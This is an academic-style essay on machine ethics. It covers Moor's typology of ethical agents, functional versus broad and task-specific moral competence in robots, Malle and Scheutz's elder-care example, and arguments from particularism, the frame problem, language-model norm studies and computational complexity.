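# Task-specific machine ethics: how far robots can be morally competent, and how norms are made executable for them

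## What moral competence in a robot means

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in line with moral norms. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe it in *Why Machine Ethics?* as concerned with what machines themselves do. This distinguishes it from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers.

A care robot in an old man's flat might find him on the floor one evening, awake and telling it not to call anyone. The right response depends on whether he is unhurt and embarrassed, or has hit his head and is confused.

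This case raises two questions. The first is how far moral competence in robots can reach, that is, whether any robot could handle this case well, along with all the other situations of this sort that nobody thought to plan for. The second is how to turn norms into instructions for a robot with a particular job. Even if the robot's makers only care about falls, they still have to decide exactly what to program it to do, when the relevant norms contain words like "dignity" and "harm" and the robot has a camera, a microphone and a phone line.

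### Four kinds of ethical machine

Most of the field sorts machines with a scheme by the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Almost any machine qualifies, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for child riders.

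An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers have already dealt with the ethics, usually as a matter of safety. For example, a cockpit alarm goes off when the plane gets too near the ground, and a cash machine checks the balance before it pays out. Both machines respond automatically, without reasoning about right and wrong.

Explicit ethical agents identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents do this too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Ordinary adult humans are the standard example.

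The boundaries between the four kinds of agent are not always sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. An alarm with one threshold is clearly implicit, but an alarm with four hundred thresholds and some rules for choosing between them is harder to classify. The roboticist Alan Winfield thinks that the step from implicit to explicit agents is much bigger than the one before it, and that a huge gap separates explicit agents from full ones, which would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

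In 2009, Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because full agency was too ambitious and implicit agency not ambitious enough. At the time, sophisticated explicit agents existed only in fiction. According to Stenseke's (2025) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *How to build nice robots*, the technical literature now contains many explicit agents of some kind. They process ethical information with logic, probability or machine learning. But Moor's scheme doesn't measure competence, because a machine counts as an explicit agent by how it reaches its decisions, and those decisions can still be terrible.

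### Functional competence and full agency

In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen replace the separate types with a continuum. The magazine Yale Scientific explains its two dimensions with household objects. Autonomy is what a machine has the power to do, and sensitivity is what inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both, since it responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace.

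The sensitivity that matters morally is sensitivity to values. An autopilot can fly a plane for hours with almost none. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have a fair amount but no power to act. Combining a lot of autonomy with very little sensitivity to values is worrying, and engineers get this combination by default if they make robots more capable and change nothing else.

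Simple machines can rely on what Wallach and Allen call operational morality, in which designers foresee the situations and build in the right responses. According to an article in Philosophy Now, a system needs functional morality once its designers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs. It must then process moral considerations itself when choosing what to do. Allen and colleagues say designers can lose the ability to predict a machine's behavior because hundreds of engineers in different companies work on its components, and sometimes nobody fully understands how the assembled machine will respond.

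Functional moral competence means reliably doing what morality requires, whether or not the machine is conscious, free or responsible. Both questions about the care robot concern this kind of competence, because the man on the floor needs the robot to do the right thing even if it has no inner life.

Moor argues that a robot needs neither consciousness nor free will to be morally competent. He draws an analogy with chess programs, which aren't conscious but play well because they get adequate information about the game and process it well. People tend to think morality requires free will because humans have to overcome temptation, but he argues that robots don't have to be built with temptations. The chess analogy seems right up to a point, but morality lacks the rulebook and final score that chess has.

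The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy reached a similar view by a different line of reasoning in a published exchange about Allen (2011), *The Future of Moral Machines*. A wise person who has to sacrifice one value for another regrets the loss, but Dancy sees no need for a machine to feel regret, have the concept of appropriateness or follow moral principles. It only has to select the appropriate option in each situation. He adds that even this is very demanding, since slight differences between situations can greatly change how one should respond.

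Stenseke presents a serious objection to the idea that robots can be morally competent, as a debate between a sceptic and a robot-builder. The sceptic says we know it is bad to punch people partly because we know what pain is like, so a machine that feels nothing cannot grasp why punching is wrong. The builder answers that a machine could be given damage sensors and learn from them what is harmful.

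The sceptic's claim may well be true of full agency, but that would not rule out functional competence. The claim can also be read as a prediction that machines without feelings will miss things that people with feelings notice. Moor accepts that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and he suggests compensating with a database of those needs and their outward signs. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether this substitute is good enough. Allen and colleagues likewise hold that only trying to build such machines will show how closely they can approximate ethical behaviour without emotions.

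Moral competence does not make a robot blameworthy when it goes wrong. Allen and colleagues compare an autonomous system that ignorantly causes harm to a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, though its designers may be at fault. They also note that this is little comfort to the people harmed, which is the reason for wanting competence. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) likewise holds that the pressing question is what kind of ethical decision-making machines can do, rather than whether a machine can be a moral agent or a legal person.

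How would anyone tell that a machine is functionally competent? Allen and colleagues describe a moral version of the Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance would predict, the machine fails. They worry that matching humans may be too low a bar. (A machine that behaved noticeably better than people would also fail, which is odd.)

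Moor preferred to ask the machine for its reasons, because people disagree so much about the right answers. He would count it as competent in an area if its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. Large language models are trained on text and can answer questions about situations, and in some robots they choose the actions. They produce persuasive justifications on request, so a good justification is still some evidence of competence, but weaker evidence than it was in 2009.

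### Broad and task-specific competence

Moor thought a robot might make some ethical decisions well in some situations and badly in others. So asking whether a robot is morally competent is usually unhelpful unless the question specifies the task.

What moral competence means for a robot depends on which of four things its designers fix in advance: the job, the setting, the users and the possible actions. For example, a robot might bring medicines to patients on one hospital ward. It has every patient's records, and it can hand over a dose, wait, repeat a reminder or fetch a nurse. Its designers have fixed all four things, so they can go through most of the situations that will come up. This robot needs task-specific competence, which is functional moral competence within one job, setting and set of users.

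In people's homes, the same robot would meet visitors, locked doors, and a grandson who offers to take the pills upstairs himself. If it also cooked and answered the phone, the list of possible situations would be endless. Broad competence is functional moral competence in situations and roles that nobody specified in advance. The distinction is one of degree, because many stages lie between the ward robot and a robot that can go anywhere and do anything, but the two extremes are very different engineering problems.

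Allen and colleagues note that a good chess computer wins games and a good robot vacuum cleaner cleans floors, so each machine's purpose supplies the standard for judging it. A multipurpose robot has no such standard. Should it rush to help a stranger if this delays its owner's errands? Should the owner be able to choose how it behaves in such cases? Allen and colleagues also observe that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear task specification. If engineers treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, they get "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits what the designers predicted.

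Limiting a robot to a fixed job makes the problem much more manageable, but even a narrow job can produce situations that nobody predicted. Matthias Scheutz, whom Stenseke quotes, argues that any everyday decision can turn into a moral dilemma in which every option might harm someone. If he is right, designers can't ignore ethics even when a robot's job is very narrow.

Moor called the chance of broad competence in the near future "undoubtedly small". He took most seriously the objection that computers lack common sense, which ethics constantly requires, and that they work best in well-defined domains. He thought a robot that hands out supplies after a hurricane might still do well enough, and that may be all disaster relief needs. He wrote this in 2007, long before large language models, and whether his forecast still holds is now one of the main disagreements among researchers.

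### Norms, value-laden terms and exceptions

A norm is a standard for what someone must, may or must not do in a given context. People follow norms without much trouble even when the wording is vague, but a robot needs an executable norm, one that lets it detect when the norm applies and carry out what it requires. Allen and colleagues mention two constraints that an engineer might consider, "Obey posted speed limits" and "Never cause harm to a human being". The speed-limit rule is already close to executable because the car can read the sign, measure its own speed and slow down. The harm rule is much further from executable because, as Stenseke points out, an agent following it has to know what harm is and which actions and states of affairs would amount to it.

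"Harm", "respectful" and "careful" are value-laden terms, which describe and evaluate at once. They cause trouble because the descriptive part is so hard to pin down. In his exchange with Allen, Dancy uses the example of "negligent" and denies that there are any general criteria of negligence that one could apply to a case. People who are competent with the concept can still tell, case by case, whether someone was negligent, and he thinks this is why American tort law rightly leaves the matter to juries.

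If Dancy is right, nobody will ever write a complete definition of "negligent" for a robot. A designer may still be able to use a proxy, which is something the robot can detect or do that stands in for a value, as spoken assent stands in for autonomy. A proxy that is good enough on one ward may not work at all in a different setting, such as the street outside.

Norms also have exceptions, as in Isaac Asimov's well-known fictional laws of robotics. His Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law", which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The "except where" clause is a defeater, meaning that it cancels or replaces the response the rule would otherwise call for.

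The First Law has no defeater, so Moor points out that robots that applied it thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm to strangers. A robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans, because most plans contain some risk. Another way to build in flexibility is to use what Allen and colleagues call soft constraints, which a machine may stretch in pursuit of other goals, unlike hard constraints, which it must never violate. Soft constraints avoid the First Law's rigidity, but somebody has to decide how far the machine may stretch them.

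### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

A top-down design starts from a moral theory or a set of principles, from which the machine works out what to do in each case. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen traced the approach to his early work with the ethicist Gary Varner, when he was asking whether a machine could compute ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. Allen and colleagues are doubtful, because the principles often recommend incompatible actions, or no action at all, and because the consequences of an act go on more or less forever, so no machine can calculate them all.

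In a bottom-up design, the machine starts without a theory and acquires its dispositions from examples, feedback or simulated evolution. Dancy, in the exchange with Allen, suggested that neural networks might learn from past cases much as children do under guidance. Engineers could then perhaps copy that competence from one machine to another, whereas every human has to learn it afresh. Allen and colleagues observe that such an upbringing is not very reliable even with humans.

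Hybrid designs combine the two. Designers fix some values or rules, and the machine learns how to apply them in its workplace. The ward robot might have a fixed rule against entering a room during an examination and learn from the nurses' corrections how often to repeat a reminder.

The choice between writing rules for a robot and training it is separate from the choice between broad and task-specific competence. A team can use either method for one hospital ward or try to use it for all of life.

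### Four positions

Researchers who agree on these terms still disagree about what anyone should build. There are four main positions, and some people hold more than one.

1. Engineers should try to build broad competence, because robots will keep ending up in situations that nobody planned for.
2. Broad competence is out of reach, because what matters morally changes with context in ways that neither rules nor training can keep up with.
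3. Engineers should build competence for one task at a time, which Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, thinks may be feasible in restricted domains even though full moral competence is unlikely.
4. Engineers should keep moral decisions out of robots altogether and make the machines safe instead, as Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue in a critique that Stenseke summarises.

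## The case that robots can become broadly competent

The best-developed case for broad competence comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz. They start from the moral abilities that people expect of one another and ask which of these a machine could have. Their main example is an elder-care robot, named Rob in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014).

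Rob is a robot that looks after a patient who can barely move. It prepares her food, makes sure she takes her medicine and has a duty to keep her pain as low as possible. It also needs a remote supervisor's permission before giving her any medication. One morning, after a bad night, she is in excruciating pain. Rob sees this in her face and offers to help her into a more comfortable position, but she asks for painkillers. Rob keeps trying to reach the supervisor, but the connection is down. It knows that the drug would be appropriate and would have no side effects. Should it give her the drug without permission, or leave her in pain?

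### The five components

Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five components: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgement, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Norms and vocabulary come first because the other three depend on them.

People can tell which norms apply from the place, the time of day, and who is dealing with whom. Rob's system of norms would have to use similar cues, such as a bedroom, a patient and a carer on duty, to activate the norms about pain and medicine but not those for business meetings. It would also have to connect concrete rules ("ask the supervisor first") to broader principles (give medicine safely) and to values (the patient's welfare). The ranking of norms shifts with context, so Rob needs to work out whether the permission rule still outranks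 pain relief when nobody can answer the phone. Rob also has to keep updating all this as people's expectations change.

The moral vocabulary covers norms ("fair", "obligation"), violations ("reckless", "intentional") and responses to violations ("blame", "excuse"). If the patient tells Rob that it is cruel to leave her like this, the word "cruel" is a strong clue that something morally important is happening. There are too many such words to start with all of them, so Malle (2016), in *Integrating Robot Ethics and Machine Morality*, suggests beginning with a few typical ones. He describes an experiment in which 300 people rated 28 verbs of moral criticism, each person on one of 12 properties. The verbs differed mainly in how intense the criticism is and whether the critic directs it at the wrongdoer. A robot could start with a handful of verbs for each of the four combinations (intense or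 mild, directed at the wrongdoer or not).

Moral judgement means detecting that something has violated a norm and then working out who deserves blame. A robot has to divide what it sees and hears into events, compare them with the norms that apply, and infer causes and intentions. People look for the agent's reasons if a violation was intentional, and otherwise ask whether the agent could and should have prevented it. For example, if a robot's supervisor fails to answer because the connection is dead, the failure is unintentional, and the question is whether someone should have set up a backup line. Malle and Scheutz see no compelling evidence that such judgements require emotion.

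To make a decision, Rob has to represent its goals and options, look for missing information, weigh the options and choose an action that it can still revise. Scheutz and Malle have made a start on this in DIARC, the control architecture they use for robots. Before each step of a plan, the software checks a list of impermissible actions. If the step is on the list, the software looks for a permissible alternative or a different plan. If there is none, a "moral reasoner", if the robot has one, judges whether breaking the rule would be less bad than keeping it. Without an override, the plan fails. Giving the drug would be on Rob's list, so Rob would first try moving the patient and calling again. If that failed, the outcome would depend on the moral reasoner.

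Scheutz and Malle sketch how that reasoning might go, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Let *a* stand for giving the drug, *p* for having permission, and O for "it is obligatory that". Rob's two duties are then:

- ¬p → O¬a (without permission, Rob must not give the drug)
- pain → Oa (if the patient is in pain, Rob must give it)

With no permission and a patient in pain, Rob must both give the drug and not give it. The suggested way out is Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". On this argument, Rob has no obligation to get permission because it cannot get it, and so it may also drop the rule against giving the drug without permission. But the last step doesn't follow, because Rob can still obey that rule by withholding the drug. Rob needs to know whether the people who made the rule wanted it to lapse when the connection fails, which depends on what the rule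 is for.

The last component is communication. If Rob gives the drug, it has broken a rule on purpose and should justify this to the supervisor. If it accidentally knocks the bottle over, it should explain what caused this and what it could do differently next time. Malle adds that a robot could rehearse the conversation before acting. If it can foresee the human's objection and has an acceptable answer, the action has passed a social test. But the robot may imagine a supervisor who is too easy to persuade, which would make the test less reliable.

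### Scheutz's argument from openness

Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that adding rules, such as one for mornings when Rob's connection is down, will never be enough. The world is open, meaning that new things and events keep turning up, and people will use robots in ways no designer imagined. Built-in precautions only cover the cases the designers thought of. The problem is worse for robots that learn on the job, because their designers have even less control over what they end up doing.

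His examples are hypothetical but involve kinds of robot that are already in use. A cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts moving, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle. A warehouse robot's safety feature stops it suddenly when it detects a worker nearby, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and is injured. Neither robot detects the harm it has caused, so neither can learn from it.

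Scheutz then considers the obvious fixes. Engineers could give the robot a list of forbidden actions, but it might then do nothing when doing nothing is wrong. They could add inaction to the list and have the robot pick the best remaining action, but sometimes the list will rule out every option. The robot could then choose whatever scores highest by its own measure of utility, but that measure may ignore moral costs. If engineers add moral costs, they have to trade them off against ordinary ones. To save energy, a robot might then call for help and wait instead of carrying a severely wounded person straight to hospital. The calculations may also take too long in an emergency.

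He concludes that robots need to reason explicitly with norms, principles and values. He thinks this is the only way to minimise the harm they do, short of a ban on autonomous robots, which he considers unrealistic.

The world's openness in this sense is hard to deny, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Scheutz draws. The vacuum cleaner hurt the cat because it did not detect the cat on top of it, not because it lacked moral principles. A robot with superb moral reasoning and the same sensors would have done the same thing. Scheutz deliberately sets perception aside to concentrate on decisions, but perception is most of the problem in this example.

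Unforeseen situations are also a problem for robots that reason about morality, because nobody has tested the robots' reasoning in those situations. To support the argument, Scheutz would need to show that these robots do less harm in such situations than simpler robots that stop and fetch a human. Scheutz gives plausible examples but doesn't make this comparison.

Scheutz argues that any everyday decision can turn into a dilemma, because for any choice that affects several people, we can imagine consequences that make every option harm someone. This shows that dilemmas are possible almost anywhere, but an engineer would also want to know how often they happen. A dilemma that comes up once in ten thousand days of care may matter less than a robot's tendency to drop things.

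Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) prefer implicit ethical agents wherever these will do, because engineers can evaluate the machine's moral choices while they are still building it. They think explicit moral reasoning is the only option when the setting is unpredictable or too complex. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence, which is much less drastic than banning all autonomous robots. Even if Scheutz is right that robots need broad competence, it doesn't follow that anyone can build it.

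### Building competence piece by piece

Malle and Scheutz are hopeful because they think moral competence consists of separate abilities. A robot might judge well without being able to decide, or do both without being able to explain itself. Children develop some of these abilities before others, and have them to varying degrees. So engineers can build one ability, test it, and give the robot a job that needs only that ability.

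Researchers could test a program's moral judgement on sentences that describe behaviour. Malle and Scheutz describe a woman, Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, which about 75 percent of people judge to be intentional. If the program is then told that she was homeless and needed a shirt, it should become more confident that she meant to take it. If it is told that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, it should reverse that judgement. A robot that did this reasonably well might earn some trust as a security monitor long before anyone trusted it to make decisions alone.

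This is a sensible way to do research, partly because engineers can trace a failure to the component that caused it. But would a robot with all five components be morally competent?

Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, objects to treating the components of moral competence as separate parts that engineers can include or leave out. He follows the psychologist Georg Lind, who defines moral competence as the ability to apply one's moral orientation, roughly the principles one prefers, consistently in varied situations. On this view, moral competence requires a moral orientation. The objection is weaker than it first appears, because a system of norms already serves much of the same purpose as an orientation, and Schmiljun himself notes how close the two are.

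Malle and Scheutz's own evidence gives a better reason for doubt. They point out that young children can detect some norm violations but still struggle to work norms into their own plans. A robot could likewise pass separate tests of judgement and planning without using its judgement when it plans. Connecting the components takes further work and needs its own tests.

Errors in one component also affect the ones after it. If Rob mistakes a grimace of pain for a yawn, the patient gets no help even if every later step works perfectly. If each of the five components worked 95 percent of the time and failed independently of the others, all five would work at once only about 77 percent of the time.

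The weakest point is probably the recognition of context, which Malle and Scheutz call the biggest challenge in detecting violations. A related worry, known in AI as the frame problem, is that a robot would have to compute every relevant consequence of every possible action. Malle replies that people don't do this either. They rely on habits and scripts in familiar cases and deliberate when a case noticeably differs from the usual one. This seems right about people, but the robot must still notice the difference. Suppose Rob's patient asks for her usual tablet at the usual time, and her speech is slightly slurred. Unless Rob detects the slurring, it has no reason to deliberate.

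Another limit of testing the components one at a time is that somebody has to choose the test cases. Good results show that the robot can handle the kinds of cases the testers thought of, but broad competence also requires handling kinds they didn't foresee.

### Everyday norms from language models

Until recently, the system of norms looked like the worst bottleneck. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle speculated that people know more norms than words in their native language. He thought it pointless to program them all in advance, and suggested that robots might learn them from film and television, with people helping the robots categorise what they saw. Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) that there was still no solid model of how humans represent, activate and learn norms.

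Large language models may have made much of this work unnecessary. Malle had already suggested that people might store norms in the same mental networks as language, so that a child who learns the word for a thing also learns what people may and may not do with it. If he is right, a machine trained on a vast amount of human writing should pick up many norms without anyone listing them.

There is now good evidence that AI models can predict how appropriate people will find everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans had rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5 then predicted the average rating for every scenario. Its predictions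 explained 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings. Three later models were each more accurate than at least 96 percent of the participants.

The comparison slightly favors the models, because they had to predict the average rating while the humans gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared standard. That is a fair point, but the two tasks still differ. The models also made some strange mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. The errors were correlated across models, so a robot that used one model to check another would miss some of them.

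This knowledge would give Rob a lot of the norms and most of the vocabulary, which is an advance on writing them down by hand. But the researchers described the situation to the models in words, whereas Rob has to work it out from a camera and a microphone. And Rob's difficulty that morning was that the two norms it already had conflicted.

The models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their correlation with the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They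 did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours like talking. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers that most resembled their own answers for the United States. A robot using one of these models in Algiers might therefore well start out with roughly American manners. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the local knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out. If the prompts are the cause, the problem may be fairly easy to fix.

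In the older argument, Scheutz wants robots to represent norms explicitly and reason with them, partly so that they can justify what they do. A language model may give the right answer without containing any norm in a form that an engineer could find and check. Relying on language models for breadth therefore means giving up some of what Scheutz wanted, unless a separate system does the reasoning.

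### What Malle asks for

Malle himself asks for less than broad competence. In his 2016 article, he wants robots to have moral competence "adequate to the application at hand", and he expects that an adequate moral agent may differ from one application to another. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz likewise want robots to learn the norms relevant to the domain where they work. They write that current robots have "at best rudimentary moral competence".

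This makes their position more plausible, but also much closer to the case for task-specific competence. They mainly defend flexibility within a role. Malle thinks that even a robot with a single job cannot run entirely on prior programming, because the people it works with are too unpredictable. But a limited role greatly reduces the number of norms it has to learn. He says that an elder-care robot may have little idea how to act in a kindergarten, but doesn't need to. It would still need some norms for behaving around children, since grandchildren may visit.

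## The case that context and change put broad competence out of reach

Visiting grandchildren are a surprise that the designers of an elder-care robot can plan for. Sceptics about broad competence think there will always be another one, and that no amount of preparation covers them all. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Which features of a situation matter morally, and whether they count for or against an action, varies with the context.
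2. No finite list of conditions captures this variation.
3. A robot can act only on what its design lets it represent.
4. So a robot will fail in situations outside the cases its designers foresaw.

Suppose a robot brings an old woman her evening tablet and she refuses it. Her refusal is normally a good reason to take the tablet away. But if she has mistaken it for a drug that made her sick last week, the robot should explain the mistake before taking it away. If she already took a tablet from the drawer an hour ago, she is right to refuse, and a robot that persuades her to take another could hurt her. The designers can add a condition for each of these cases, but the sceptics think they will never cover every case.

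Even if all the premises are true, it follows at most that the robot will sometimes fail. A robot can be reliable enough to count as functionally competent without being perfect. To show that broad competence is out of reach, sceptics also need to show that the failures would be frequent or terrible, and none of the premises is about how often or how badly the robot would fail.

### Why morality may not fit into rules

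Doubt that a list of rules can capture morality is older than machine ethics. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that morality is uncodifiable. If a kind person tried to write down everything she knows about kindness, she would still meet cases in which applying her rules mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had forgotten nothing and had not changed her mind. On McDowell's view, her knowledge is an ability to see what a situation calls for, and her rules are rough summaries of what she has seen so far.

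He supports this with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Giving him a further rule for applying the first one doesn't help, because he could misapply that too. People follow rules in the same way because their upbringing gives them a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

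Computers add 2 perfectly well, so whatever the example shows about the nature of rules, it doesn't show that machines follow them less reliably than people do. The argument against robots therefore depends on McDowell's other claim, that moral cases are too irregular for any code. This is plausible, but examples from arithmetic can't establish it.

Jonathan Dancy gives a different reason for doubt, known as the holism of reasons. If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to her. But if you learn that she stole it from a library, having borrowed it from her is no longer a reason to give it back to her. Dancy thinks all moral reasons can depend on context in this way. According to Marrone's *A particularistic moral mind* (2021), he concludes that there are no general moral principles and that acting morally does not consist in applying principles to cases.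 This position is called moral particularism.

One reply is that a principle can include its exceptions, as in "return what you borrowed to the lender, unless she stole it". The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that reasons can change with context even if morality consists entirely of principles, as long as those principles specify how. Cecchini, in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, also finds the argument from holism unconvincing, and prefers the view that there are several general moral reasons.

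Particularists can answer that the exceptions have exceptions. Perhaps the friend only stole the book back from a library that had stolen it from her. This is a fair reply, but it means holism alone doesn't establish the second premise. Particularists also need the claim that the exceptions never run out, and nobody has proved that.

### Lists that nobody could write

There is good reason to doubt that the exceptions are endless in the sense the argument requires. A decent person handles them with a finite brain, so some finite physical system can do the same, though it doesn't follow that anybody could write down how. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini 2010) emphasizes the notion of a surveyable standard, meaning one of limited length and complexity. The second premise is far more believable if it is about surveyable lists. It then implies that rule sets written by hand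 will have gaps, which is a serious problem for robots that rely on them. It doesn't apply to a trained network with billions of adjustable numbers, because such a network is not a surveyable list.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might learn to judge moral cases without principles. To test this, Guarini trained small recurrent networks, which take in a description one item at a time, on short cases of killing and letting die. The cases included details such as the agent's motive and the consequences, and a verdict on whether the act was permissible. The networks learned to classify cases without being given a moral rule.

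So far this favours Dancy. But when Guarini analysed what such a network had learned, he found that it had arranged the cases by similarity, and that standards such as "killing counts against an act" helped make sense of the arrangement. These are contributory standards, which give a feature some weight without settling the verdict. He concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of some kinds of principle.

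Guarini's networks are evidence that a machine can learn moral classifications that nobody has codified. This evidence is limited in the same way as the results on everyday norms, because Guarini had already put the cases into words and left out irrelevant details such as the wallpaper.

### The frame problem

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with representing actions in logic. If a robot moves a cup, its program must include the cup's new location, but also that the table is still brown, the door is still shut, and so on for everything the action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later widened this into the question of how any system can find the few relevant facts without checking all the others.

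Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery without working out that the bomb, on the same wagon, will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They design the third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of them, one at a time, until the bomb goes off.

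The moral version of the problem is at least as hard. Almost anything could affect whether the old woman should take her tablet, including an open drawer, a phone call from her doctor, or what she had for lunch. A robot would never act if it had to check everything, but if it checks only a fixed list, it will miss any relevant fact the list leaves out.

People can pick out what matters in a situation, so the frame problem can't be insoluble in principle. It was always worst for systems that reason step by step from written facts, and trained networks don't work like that. The language models that Strimling and colleagues tested rated reading in church without first ruling out irrelevant details such as the colour of the pews. For situations already described in words, the frame problem looks much less difficult than it did in 1984. Tests of moral sensitivity are still needed to show whether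 a network picks out the right features in a live scene.

Two of the premises, that context changes what matters and that no finite list captures the change, are claims of principle. If they are true, they are true of every future machine and of people as well. The premise about representation is also true of everything if it only means that nothing can respond to what it cannot register. But for the argument to work, it has to mean that designers decide in advance which features the robot can register. That is a claim about particular kinds of machine. It accurately described most robots for decades, but it is less true of a robot that runs on a large language model.

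### Perceiving, judging relevance, weighing and adapting

A robot can go wrong about context in several ways, and they need different remedies. The robot with the tablet might not detect that the drawer is open and that one tablet is missing from the packet. The vacuum cleaner that hurt the cat failed in this way. Such failures are mostly a limit of present machines, and better sensors will reduce them, although a human carer would also miss some of these things.

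The robot might instead detect the open drawer but treat it as untidiness. It would then have misjudged what is relevant, which is a small-scale version of the frame problem. More cameras would, if anything, make this worse by adding details to sort through.

Suppose the robot also represents the possibility that she has already taken the tablet. It then has to weigh a possible double dose against a possible missed one, and both against her wish to be left in peace, with no agreed scale for doing so. Thoughtful people with all the facts still disagree about such cases, so of all the limits, this one looks most like a limit in principle, and it is not specific to robots.

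Circumstances also change. If the woman's daughter moves in and takes charge of the medicines, the robot's once helpful reminders become interference. A robot that finished its training last year will keep giving them. Learning from what people do would help only up to a point. If the daughter skips the evening dose three days in a row, the doctor may have changed the prescription, or the daughter may be neglecting her mother. The same behaviour fits both explanations, so a robot that updates its norms by watching would sometimes learn neglect. It needs to find out who has the authority to change the norm and whether that person has done so. A robot could ask, as an attentive human carer would, but only if it recognises that it needs to.

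### How the options multiply

Weighing is also difficult because of the amount of calculation it requires. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) examines how this calculation grows as moral problems get bigger. Stenseke starts with the generous assumption that the machine has an oracle that instantly supplies the moral value of any outcome. Choosing a single action is then easy, because ten possible actions require only ten questions to the oracle.

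Plans are much harder, because the value of doing two things together may not be the sum of their separate values. Suppose the robot in the opening example can ask the man on the floor where it hurts, fetch a blanket, phone his daughter or call an ambulance. Each of these four actions is either in the plan or out of it, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 plans that contain at least one action.

The order also matters. If the robot phones the daughter before it talks to him, it takes away his chance to object. With order included, there are 4 plans with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four, for a total of 64. In general, *n* actions give 2ⁿ − 1 plans if order is irrelevant, and the sum of *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! for *k* from 1 to *n* if order matters. Ten actions give 9,864,100 ordered plans. Twenty give about 6.6 × 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more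 than two hundred years to check them all.

A real robot has no oracle to tell it what its actions will cause, so it must also predict their effects. Stenseke draws on proofs that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is intractable, meaning roughly that the time required grows too fast for any computer to keep up. Even approximating those probabilities is intractable in general. The problem gets harder when the situation keeps changing. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten manager with more children than babysitters. Any unwatched child may be getting into mischief, and the manager's information about that child goes out of date. In the general form of this problem, it is intractable to find the best way to divide the babysitters' attention, or even one guaranteed to be close to the best.

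Following rules looks like a way out, because looking up a response takes almost no time. Stenseke replies that this only works if the robot correctly recognises what kind of situation it is in and the stored response is right in every situation of that kind. Those are exactly the two things that sceptics doubt. (An earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, put evaluating actions by their consequences and by duties in the same complexity class. Stenseke thinks the comparison depends too much on how one frames each theory to have a general answer.)

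Learning doesn't remove the difficulty either. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method does well on every possible task. Each method succeeds by assuming something about the world, and it does badly when that assumption is false.

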